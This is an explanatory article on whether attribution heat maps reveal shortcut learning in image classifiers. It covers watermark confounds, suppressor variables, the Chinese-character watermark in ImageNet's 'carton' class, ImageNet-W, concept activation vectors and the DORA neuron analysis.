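Many of the maps changed a lot. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its pixels. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. So a confounded network could rely on the watermark as much as before while its map gave the watermark less importance than the same spot in a picture without it. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, adding the watermark still raised the importance of its pixels.

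Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a formula for one common type of attribution in a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs:

attribution of input i = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the input's weight, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients has the same form but replaces the average with a fixed reference value, often 0.

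Suppose a light watermark pixel has the value 0.9 and a weight of 2. Relative to a reference value of 0, its attribution is 1.8. If the scale is reversed so that 0 means white instead of black, the pixel's value becomes 0.1, and a model needs a weight of −2 and a different constant to compute the same output. The attribution is now −0.2, a ninth of its earlier size, although the picture and the output haven't changed. It is smaller because the pixel is now compared with white instead of black, and a light pixel differs little from white.

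So the method instead measures how much the pixel matters compared with white. This helps explain the reversal, which is still just as much of a problem for users who don't know which reference their software uses. It does not explain why the two variants of LRP moved in opposite directions.

The lightness experiment tested a cue that covers the whole picture. It used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter.

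The confounded networks had an AUC of 0.97 on pictures with the same confound and only 0.64 on the balanced ones, so they relied heavily on lightness. Yet with four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel depended mainly on the test picture, rising in lightened pictures and falling in darkened ones regardless of how the network was trained. If a network uses darkness as evidence for "animal", lightness should matter as much in a darkened picture as in a lightened one. But methods that compare pixel values with 0 tend to give darker pixels less importance because their values are smaller.

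Deconvolution did better here. It gave lightness more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures for the confounded networks, and showed no such difference for the others. A map of what the network has learned should do this, but the effect was small, and Deconvolution did not do similarly well with the watermarks.

### Inputs that help without saying anything about the class

There is another reason why importance need not mean that a cue predicts the class. A *suppressor variable* is an input that tells us nothing about the class by itself but helps a model to clean up another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two inputs. One is the signal plus noise, and the other is the same noise alone. With a signal of 1 or −1 for the two classes and noise of 3 or −3, there are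 four cases:

| Class | Noise | Signal plus noise | Noise alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The noise is 3 or −3 equally often in both classes, so the noise alone cannot predict the class. The sign of the noisy signal gives the right class in only two of the four cases. But a model that subtracts the noise from the noisy signal is right every time, so the best model has to give the noise a weight of −1.

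In the top row, LRP would split the output of 1 into contributions of 4 and −3. If we take absolute values, 43% of the importance goes to an input unrelated to the class. Wilming and colleagues show that several other popular methods also give such inputs importance. The noise need not be identical in both inputs. If it has strengths s₁ and s₂ in the two inputs and a correlation of c between them, the best linear model weights the inputs in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, so the suppressor gets a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated.

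*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high. A translucent watermark in a photograph could work in a similar way. The part over plain background shows how much brightness the watermark adds, and a network could subtract that amount where the watermark covers the dog.

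Deleting an input does not show whether it is a suppressor. If we set the noise input to zero in the table, the model gets two of the four cases wrong, so the input looks important. Changing only the noise input from 3 to 6 in the top row changes the output from 1 to −2, so by an intervention test the model relies on this input. But if the noise itself rises from 3 to 6, the two inputs rise to 7 and 6, and the output is still 1. Relying on a suppressor therefore helps as long as the two inputs keep moving together, and removing it to "repair" the model would make the model worse.

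One remedy is to look at the data as well as the model. The *Pattern* method, which Wilming and colleagues also examine, measures how each input varies with the model's output. In the table, this covariance is 1 for the noisy signal and exactly 0 for the noise. Pattern was designed for linear models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in non-linear ones.

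Suppressors do not seem to be the main reason for the cat-and-dog results. Only the balanced networks could have benefited in training from learning to subtract an uninformative watermark. Their maps gave the watermark less importance than the maps of networks that had never seen one, whereas suppression should have led to more.

### Influence and learned association

An attribution map might correctly show which parts of the picture influenced this output, or it might correctly show which parts the network had learned to associate with the class. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four facts about a person, which did not include body mass index. An attribution that is true to the model gives body mass index no importance, while one that is true to the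 data gives it some because it is correlated with facts the model uses. Chen and colleagues argue that neither is right for every purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what would change the model's decision, while a biologist looking for cancer genes cares about the data.

Haufe and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind *Feature salience*, set a condition of the second kind. They argue that, for purposes such as finding shortcuts, a method should mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. By this standard, a method is wrong to mark a watermark as important for a network trained on images without watermarks, because the network could not have learned any association.

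But the watermark did influence those networks. Their AUC was 0.90 without watermarks, 0.87 on the balanced test pictures and 0.85 on the confounded ones. The balanced and confounded sets contain equally many watermarks, so if the watermark only hid parts of the animals, the two scores should be similar. The lower score on the confounded set, where most watermarks are on dogs, suggests that the watermark tended to shift the output away from "dog". The gap is small and the networks varied, but it also appeared with watermarks in random places and with inverted colours. A map that marks the watermark may therefore show a real influence on the output.

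This defence is only partly convincing. When watermarks appeared at random on the test pictures, the AUC of the confounded networks fell by about 7 points, compared with 3 points for the networks that had never seen a watermark and less than 1 point for the balanced ones. If the importance assigned to the watermark reflected its influence on the network, the confounded networks should probably have had the highest importance values, but the never-watermarked networks did. AUC is an imperfect measure of that influence, because it would not change if the watermark lowered the dog score by the same amount in every picture, but the mismatch still counts against the defence.

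Absolute values make the maps harder to interpret. Suppose two watermark pixels contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to the "dog" score. Their contributions cancel, yet their total importance is 1. Absolute values also hide whether a network treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" or for "cat". LRP maps have signs, which the horse study used. Comparing signed maps might have separated the confounded networks from the others more clearly, but *Feature salience* does not report such a comparison.

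The researchers could also have tested the maps more directly, because they had every test picture with and without the watermark. They could have measured how much the watermark changed each network's score and compared that change with the map. If the map marked the watermark strongly on pictures where the score hardly changed, it would misrepresent what influenced the score as well as what the network had learned.

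The experiment also used only one kind of small network, the methods' default settings, one strength of shortcut and a conspicuous watermark with up to 80% opacity. Clark and colleagues say they avoided tuning the methods because real users rarely know the right answer to tune them towards. They also could not control how much information the animals themselves provided. The results refute the idea that high importance always means a learned shortcut, but they do not show that salience dominates every map of every network.

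### Earlier checks and possible ways out

Researchers had noticed the resemblance to edge detectors before. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some methods produce maps that do not depend on the model or the training data. One of its tests replaces a network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. If the maps barely change, they cannot show what the network learned. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A method can pass it without identifying the cues the network learned, because passing shows only that the weights affect the map.

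Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to the direct test. They planted a hospital tag in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs, then measured how often adding the tag to a picture switched the prediction to the tag's class. They counted a network as normal only if this happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every class. The maps of normal networks still resembled a map that marks only the tag, with a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag. The tag may have changed the normal networks' class scores without changing their predictions, but this is better evidence that maps can exaggerate a cue's influence on decisions.

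The opposite error also occurred, as the maps did not reliably reveal a blurred background when it was the planted cue, even for networks that depended on it. In a study with 200 participants, people using heat maps could not reliably reject the faulty models, even when they had been warned which cue to look for.

*Feature salience* does not seem to have drawn a direct published reply, but the 2022 study drew one from Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022). In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, they trained a separate classifier to tell from a heat map whether it came from a network with a shortcut. They used simple computer-drawn shapes and 100 networks of each kind for each planted cue. The classifier was right about 72 to 83% of the time on networks it had not seen, often because of differences people could not see. So the maps did contain information about the shortcut, but extracting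 it took many networks whose behaviour the researchers already knew.

Comparing importance rankings over a whole collection of pictures takes fewer networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks the regions of each test picture by importance and combines the rankings over all the pictures. It does this for the network under audit, for one trained on balanced data and for one trained to recognise the suspected cue, such as a patient's sex. The audited network may be using the cue if its ranking resembles the cue detector's more than the balanced network's ranking does. In experiments on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measure varied with how strongly the cue was linked to the label in the training data. Comparing networks on the same pictures should cancel out much of the effect of salience,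 since a bright edge is equally bright for all of them. The evidence is still a correlation, and the method needs balanced data to train one of the networks.

Another approach traces an output back to the training pictures. In the experiment with a patch on dog pictures, the method of *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* placed more of its importance on the patch as the patch became more common in training. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a similar test for other methods, with a coloured block on 0 to 100% of the training pictures in steps of 10%. Testing several shortcut strengths is more informative than testing one, because it shows whether importance rises and falls with the network's actual dependence on the shortcut.

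### Why the horse experiments survive the criticism

*Feature salience* treats the horse study as two observations: a heat map marked a watermark, and the watermark was more common in one class. Its own results show that these two observations are not enough to establish that a classifier relies on the watermark. But it does not discuss the edited pictures, which are better evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted the watermark onto a car picture, it found one there. These tests measured the classifier's output, so a bias in the heat maps cannot have produced the result.

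The Fisher vector classifier was trained on images of horses with the tag, and both edits changed its answer in the direction this predicts. The same edits hardly affected the deep network. The tag's effect is therefore not well explained as the disturbance any unfamiliar mark might cause, such as the watermark's effect on networks trained without one. A suppressor is not a good explanation either, since the tag was strongly associated with horses.

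Salience also doesn't explain why the two models' maps of the same tagged picture differed so much. If the tag's sharp letters had determined the maps, the deep network's map should have marked them too, but it marked the horse and rider. This comparison is less controlled than the edits, because the two models used different versions of LRP and received the picture at different resolutions.

The criticism applies to the parts of the horse study that depend on heat maps alone, such as the inference that the Fisher vector classifier also used wooden hurdles. Hurdles have strong edges and often bright stripes, so a map might highlight them even if they contributed little to the classifier's output.

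## Chinese characters and the ImageNet class "carton"

A heat map can suggest which cues to test, though it can't establish that a network relies on them. Such suggestions are most useful for a collection like ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs, too many to look through by hand. Anders and colleagues searched it with an extended version of spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method that sorted the horse heat maps into groups. They found, among other cues, a watermark in Chinese characters printed across many training photographs of the class "carton".

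Later experiments showed that pasting such Chinese characters onto other pictures makes many networks more likely to classify them as "carton". Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) say in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the characters spell the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. They suspect that the characters and cartons were already associated on the web pages the pictures came from.

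### Ranking a thousand classes

In the original SpRAy, a person looks at the eigenvalues for each class and judges whether the heat maps fall into separate groups. That is feasible for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, but not for 1,000. Anders and colleagues replaced this judgement with a score, τ, for each class. They applied it to VGG16, an older convolutional network that researchers still often study:

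1. Compute a heat map for every picture of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and link similar maps.
2. Turn the links into coordinates, so that maps with strong links between them lie close together.
3. Divide the maps into clusters several times, with different methods or numbers of clusters.
4. Score how well separated the clusters are each time, and average the scores.

The coordinates come from the graph Laplacian, the table whose eigenvalues SpRAy uses. Each eigenvalue has an *eigenvector*, a list with one number per map. In the earlier example, a weak link of 0.1 joined two pairs of maps, and the second eigenvalue was about 0.1. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue is roughly 0.52, 0.47, −0.47 and −0.52. Used as coordinates, these numbers place the two pairs far apart.

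Anders and colleagues computed the score with *Fisher discriminant analysis*, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. With a single coordinate, the between-cluster scatter is the sum of (μₖ − μ)², where μₖ is the average of cluster k and μ is the overall average. The within-cluster scatter is the sum of each map's squared distance from its own cluster's average. For the two pairs, the two scatters are about 0.49 and 0.0025, so their ratio is roughly 200. If the middle link were as strong as the others, the coordinates would be 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, and the ratio would drop to about 3. The real score uses several coordinates and a normalised version of this ratio.

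Anders and colleagues tried the score on handwritten digits first. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its training pictures and trained a separate network. Six of the networks had a high τ, and five of these six fell below 30% accuracy when every test digit had the colour. But a low τ doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the network trained with coloured eights often mistook coloured digits for eights even though its τ was close to 0.

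The researchers reached the same conclusion for ImageNet after checking by hand the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score was good at separating classes with a suspicious cue from those without one. In the other two groups it did hardly better than chance, and even the bottom 20 included some suspicious cues. The check depends on the researchers' opinion of what counts as suspicious, and it tests only whether a cue is present, not whether VGG16 relies on it.

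The search led them to these candidates, among others:

- "laptop", with a strikingly high score: many near-copies of one computer-generated picture of a laptop lid, each with a different pattern on it
- "garbage truck": a watermark in the bottom left corner
- "stole": the heads of shop mannequins wearing the stoles
- "mountain bike": a grey border with a watermark
- "swimming trunks": men's upper bodies
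- "jigsaw puzzle": the outlines of the pieces
- "carton": Chinese characters across the centre, and a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right

Some of these are less clearly faults than others. The outlines of the pieces are arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and in many pictures in the class they are the only sign that it is one. The clusters also aren't sorted into good and bad. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score showed ordinary swimming trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies came third out of 32.

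To test some of the candidates, Anders and colleagues pasted them onto all the test pictures of 100 classes. The Chinese characters clearly lowered accuracy. The garbage truck watermark hardly affected it, which surprised the researchers because the heat maps had marked that watermark strongly. The Latin watermark, which belongs to the online marketplace Alibaba, also had little effect. It appears in many classes, so it is less useful for identifying any one of them. The search based on heat maps found these cues, but only the pasting test showed how much each one affected the classifier's decisions.

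### Concept activation vectors

It is easy to paste a watermark onto a picture, but hard to add a mannequin's head without changing much else. For cues of this kind, Anders and colleagues altered the network's activations instead, using *concept activation vectors*, a method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Such a vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for some property, such as stripes. Researchers obtain and use it as follows:

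1. They collect one set of pictures with the property and another set without it.
2. They run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and record the activations, so that each picture becomes a list of numbers, a.
3. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It computes v·a + b, where v is a list of weights, and answers "yes" if the result is positive.
4. They scale v to length 1 and use it as the concept direction.
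5. They measure the slope of a class's logit f along v, which is ∇f(a)·v. This is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move slightly in that direction.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for "Chinese watermark" is v = (0.6, 0.8). If the "carton" logit rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first neuron's activation and by 1 for each unit increase in the second's, its slope along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Moving the activations by 0.1 along v then raises the logit by about 0.2. If those rates were 4 and −3, the slope would be 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The linear classifier would detect the watermark equally well in both cases, but in the second the watermark would not affect the "carton" logit. Steps 1 to 3 therefore test whether the network encodes a cue, and step 5 uses a small intervention to test whether a logit responds to it.

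The result depends on how well the direction represents the property. A linear classifier's weights are chosen to *detect* a property, and they may not match how the activations change when the property appears. In the earlier example of suppressor variables, the best classifier subtracts the noise, so its weights are 1 and −1, but going from one class to the other changes only the first input on average. A logit that depended only on the second input would have a slope of about −0.7 along the classifier's direction, although the property doesn't affect that input.

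*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of computing concept directions, some of which avoid this problem. The simplest takes the average activations of the pictures with the property and subtracts the average of those without it. In the example, this gives (2, 0), which correctly leaves out the second input.

The choice of pictures matters too. Anders and colleagues found pictures of stoles with rounded corners, but they all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so a direction computed from them would represent the stole as well as the corners.

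To test the mannequin heads, the researchers added the concept vector to the activations of pictures from 100 classes. At one intermediate layer (layer 4), the average logit of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the "stole" logit rose from 0.11 to 0.53, with logits scaled so that the largest for each picture has a size of 1. The vector therefore affects the decision. To check whether it represents mannequin heads, the researchers made heat maps for the linear classifier itself. At layer 4, the maps marked both the heads and the stoles, so the rise in the "stole" logit may be partly legitimate. At the deeper layer 10, the maps marked the heads almost exclusively. Adding the vector there still raised "stole" relative to the correct class, but on average the correct class stayed ahead, so the evidence that VGG16 relies on the heads is weaker than it would seem from layer 4 alone.

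Concept activation vectors also cannot reveal a cue that nobody has thought of, because step 1 requires pictures sorted by that cue. Before anyone noticed the Chinese characters, nobody had a reason to sort the carton pictures by whether the characters appeared in them. Anders and colleagues got around this by using SpRAy's clusters as the two sets.

### Splitting one heat map into several

In many "carton" pictures, the watermark's Chinese characters lie over the box. An ordinary heat map highlights that area but doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the box or the writing, and Li and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier work missed the watermark. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to split the heat map into several, each for a different pattern of activations.

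They take the activations a at one layer and divide the activation space into *subspaces* at right angles to one another. A subspace is a set of directions, stored as the columns of a matrix Uₖ. Adding up the parts of a that lie in each subspace gives back a exactly, so the division doesn't change the network's output. The relevance of subspace k for the output is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

Here c contains each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 and relevances of 6 and −1, so c = (2, −1) and the total relevance is 5. Take two subspaces with one direction each, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first subspace's share of the relevance is (4/√2) × (1/√2) = 2 and the second's is (2/√2) × (3/√2) = 3, which still add up to 5. LRP can then carry each share back to the pixels separately, producing one heat map per subspace.

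There are infinitely many ways to divide the space, and the method searches for a division that meets two aims. Each subspace should be highly relevant for some pictures rather than slightly relevant for all, and the total relevance should be spread fairly evenly over the subspaces. The researchers express both aims with generalised averages. For the first, they square a subspace's relevances, average them and take the square root. A subspace with relevances of 4 and 0 on two pictures then scores about 2.8, while one with relevances of 2 and 2 scores 2. For the second, they average the square roots of the subspaces' scores and square the result, so two subspaces that score 4 and 0 get a combined score of 1, while two that score 2 each get 2.

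Ordinary methods such as principal component analysis find the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not the output depends on them. This method can leave out variation that doesn't affect the output, because c reflects how the output responds. For "basketball", it produced separate maps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

Chormai and colleagues applied the method to "carton" in VGG16 with four subspaces. The heat maps for one subspace, S4, clearly marked the Chinese characters. The relevance of S4 separated pictures with the characters from pictures without them with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters. Nobody had to sort pictures beforehand, but someone had to look at example maps and recognise the characters, which the researchers already knew about from the earlier work.

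They also tested how the watermark affects decisions, using "carton" and four classes that VGG16 often confuses with it: "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe". When they pasted Chinese watermarks onto 25% of the pictures that didn't show cartons, accuracy fell from around 82% to 76%. If the five classes have equally many pictures, only a fifth of all pictures received a watermark, so a 6-point drop means that the classification changed from right to wrong for about three in ten of those.

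Subtracting S4's unusually high relevance from the "carton" logit raised accuracy on the watermarked test by 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 points from retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures. Correcting S4 alone recovered over half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that this subspace carries much of the watermark's influence, at least for classes that already look like cartons.

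### A watermark on every test picture

Li and colleagues tested the watermark on all 1,000 classes and dozens of networks. They present it as a newly discovered shortcut, although Anders and colleagues had described it two years earlier. Li's test set, *ImageNet-W*, consists of ImageNet's validation pictures with the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times across the middle in white, half-transparent characters. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the six characters are each 36 pixels in size and span almost the whole width.

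ImageNet's validation pictures of cartons don't have the watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, recognised 48% of them, compared with 76% of pictures overall. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points, to about 88%. Covering part of an object normally makes it harder to recognise, so the rise is strong evidence that the network relies on the watermark.

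Across all classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The networks in the paper's main comparison lost an average of 10.7 percentage points, though Li and colleagues write this as a percentage.

| Network | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes (points) | Change, "carton" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
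| Larger transformer (ViT-H/14), pre-trained by filling in hidden patches | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| Same size, pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), trained on pictures with captions | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |

The large transformers lost little accuracy overall, yet one still gained 30 percentage points on cartons. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so each carton picture counts for 2 percentage points, and CLIP's 12-point gain amounts to six pictures. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, but Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

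The loss over all classes includes effects other than the "carton" shortcut. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose about a hundredfold, from 0.07% to about 7.6%, but this can explain only part of the 26.7-point loss. The characters also cover part of the object, and they may push the output towards other classes. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many classes besides "carton".

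Li and colleagues compared several texts on ResNet-50:

| Text of the watermark | Change, all classes (points) | Change, "carton" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Latin letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
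| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. The table supports this only in part. The writing need not name a carton factory, but two Chinese texts differ by 20 points in how much they lower accuracy over all classes, and English lowers accuracy about as much as the Chinese numbers do while adding far less to "carton". The network seems to respond to dense, complex strokes like those in its training pictures, and Li and colleagues explain the differences the same way. They chose the text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect, so ResNet-50's 26.7 points are the worst case among the texts they tried.

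Researchers still use the test. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, changed how a vision transformer combines information from different patches, so that poorly matching patches count against each other. They trained transformers from scratch with and without the change, and the change reduced both the loss over all classes and the gain for "carton". Zaigrajew and colleagues adapted ImageNet-W to evaluate methods that remove a concept direction from a model's activations.

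### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues found that training a network not to use one shortcut often makes it rely more on another. Their paper's title refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The clearest evidence comes from *UrbanCars*, a set of images they assembled from cut-out photographs, in which a network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, for example a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars.

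An ordinarily trained network classified 97.6% of pictures with this mix correctly. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background didn't match the car and 11.2 points lower when only the object didn't match. When neither matched, accuracy dropped by 69.2 points to about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

One remedy is to discard training pictures until each kind of car appears equally often on each kind of background. This eliminated the loss from a wrong background, but the loss from a wrong object rose from about 11 to 36 points. Balancing the objects instead raised the loss from a wrong background from about 15 to 60 points. Some of these increases may come from the smaller training set, since balancing the backgrounds leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures. But a method that keeps every picture and gives more weight to the groups with the most errors also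 raised the loss from a wrong object, to 27 points. This loss probably rises because a network that can no longer use the background can still use the object, which gives the right answer 95% of the time.

The evidence from ImageNet is less clear. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in the style of various artworks, which makes surface texture useless as a cue. The watermark increased its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. Repainting keeps the outlines of the characters and sometimes makes them stand out more, so the network can still use the watermark. Over all classes, however, the watermark lowered this network's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network. By this measure its dependence on the watermark did not grow, although the comparison is difficult because its accuracy without the watermark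 was only 60.1%.

In a more controlled comparison, they kept ResNet-50's features fixed and retrained only the last layer. Training with repainted pictures, or with objects moved to new backgrounds, raised the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points. That is a difference of three pictures, and the loss over all classes changed by about half a point or less. The effect on UrbanCars is far too large to dismiss as a few pictures, but the experimenters had made both shortcuts in that dataset almost perfectly reliable.

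*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that researchers still lacked a theory of when the effect occurs. It also notes that real datasets contain several shortcuts, while any set of edited images covers only some of them. A network that passes ImageNet-W after a repair may therefore rely more on an untested cue than it did before.

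## Neurons that detect watermarks, found without any data

The searches described so far all start from photographs. A heat map can reveal the watermark on "carton" pictures only if somebody has those pictures, and companies often publish a trained network without the pictures they trained it on. DORA, short for "data-agnostic representation analysis", starts from the network's neurons instead. It generates artificial images that strongly activate each neuron, uses them to measure how similar the neurons are, and picks out the neurons that resemble few others. Bykov and colleagues first released DORA in June 2022, revised it until July 2023, and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

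One method for finding neurons that detect watermarks is based on the idea that they should behave differently from neurons that detect fur or wheels, because ImageNet has no class for watermarks. It identified neurons that respond to Chinese characters in three widely used networks, and one that responds to Latin letters. The method needed no photographs to find these candidates, but photographs were used to check them.

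### Generating an image for one neuron

During training, engineers adjust a network's weights to suit the pictures. In *activation maximisation*, they keep the weights fixed and adjust a picture until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The picture starts as random noise, and the program repeats one step many times, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

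Here x is the picture, f(x) is the neuron's activation and η is the size of the step. For each pixel, the derivative gives how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter.

Suppose a neuron takes two pixels and computes 3 times the first minus 2 times the second. Both pixels start at 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. The derivatives are 3 and −2, so a step of size 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.8 and 0.3 and raises the activation to 1.8. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, two more steps bring the pixels to 1 and 0 and the activation to 3. The resulting picture shows a bright pixel next to a dark one, so this neuron detects an edge.

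In a deep network the derivatives change with every step, and the program may end up with different pictures depending on the noise it started from. There is also a more serious difficulty, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe in *Feature Visualization* (2017). If the program simply maximises the activation, the picture fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but don't occur in real life. They discuss three kinds of remedy:

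- penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also real edges
- shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture slightly before each step, so that a pattern has to excite the neuron in many positions
- using a second model that has learned what photographs look like, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which model a detail came from

Bykov and colleagues used the method from *Feature Visualization*, which builds the picture from coarse and fine wave patterns and adjusts those instead of single pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) also uses wave patterns, but fixes the strength of each one and changes only how they line up, to keep the pictures close to natural ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints on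 the pictures can introduce biases of their own.

Even a clear picture may show only part of what a neuron responds to. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the generated picture looks like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all shared a fur texture. Photographs that excited the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single description fits it well.

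### The "Star Wars" neuron

Another method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that excite the neuron most. These are usually easier to understand than generated pictures, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. But as with the huskies in snowy pictures, the photographs don't reveal which of the things they show excites the neuron. A generated picture can separate these things, because the program should add snow only if snow raises the activation.

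A search also fails if the collection doesn't contain what the neuron detects. Bykov and colleagues give the example of unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that are not public. The pictures generated for this unit suggest that it detects things related to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures. Some ImageNet photograph still scores highest for the unit, so somebody who looked only at the top photographs would reach a wrong conclusion about what it detects.

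The *Star Wars* interpretation has some independent support. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) introduces a related technique that looks for text matching a neuron, and its results for unit 744 also point to *Star Wars*. A more direct check would be to show the network stills from the films alongside stills from other science fiction.

The same problem can affect an audit for watermarks. If the auditor's photographs contain no Chinese characters, a neuron that detects them will be represented by whatever looks most like them, perhaps a fence or a bookshelf. The auditor could then easily mistake the neuron for a detector of fine vertical lines.

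### The extreme-activation distance

A network can have thousands of neurons in one layer, so looking at generated pictures one by one takes a long time. Bykov and colleagues therefore developed the *extreme-activation distance*, which compares two neurons by how strongly each responds to the pictures generated for the other.

For neurons A and B, the program first generates a few pictures that excite A and a few that excite B. It then records the average activation of both neurons on each set, which gives two pairs of numbers:

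r_A = (A's activation on A's pictures, B's activation on A's pictures)

r_B = (A's activation on B's pictures, B's activation on B's pictures)

Each pair is an arrow in a plane, and the distance depends on the angle between the arrows:

d(A, B) = √(1 − cos(r_A, r_B)) / √2

Suppose A's pictures excite A and B by 10 and 8, and B's pictures excite them by 7 and 9. The cosine is the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two arrows:

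cos = (10 × 7 + 8 × 9) / (√164 × √130) ≈ 0.97

The distance is then about 0.12, so the two neurons respond to much the same things. If neither neuron responded to the other's pictures, the arrows could be (10, 0) and (0, 9), which are at right angles, so the cosine would be 0 and the distance about 0.71. The distance exceeds 0.71 only if the cosine is negative, for instance when each neuron's pictures push the other's activation below zero. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so 0.71 is the maximum distance between their neurons.

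This is the pairwise version. In the layer-wise version, each arrow has one number for every neuron in the layer, so two neurons are close if their pictures excite the whole layer in a similar way.

The program can also compute the distance from photographs. It divides a collection into blocks and takes from each block the photograph that activates the neuron most. Photographs also let Bykov and colleagues put all neurons on a common scale, by subtracting each neuron's average activation and dividing by its usual variation. The data-free version can't calculate these values, so it uses the raw activations.

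This matters if neurons have a high activation for every picture. Adding 5 to every number in the example of unrelated neurons gives (15, 5) and (5, 14), and the distance falls from 0.71 to 0.44, although the neurons have no more in common than before. Bykov and colleagues compared the two versions on the 1,000 class logits of ResNet18 to see how much such effects matter in practice. The angles were mostly similar, and they agreed more closely when the program took more steps to generate each picture.

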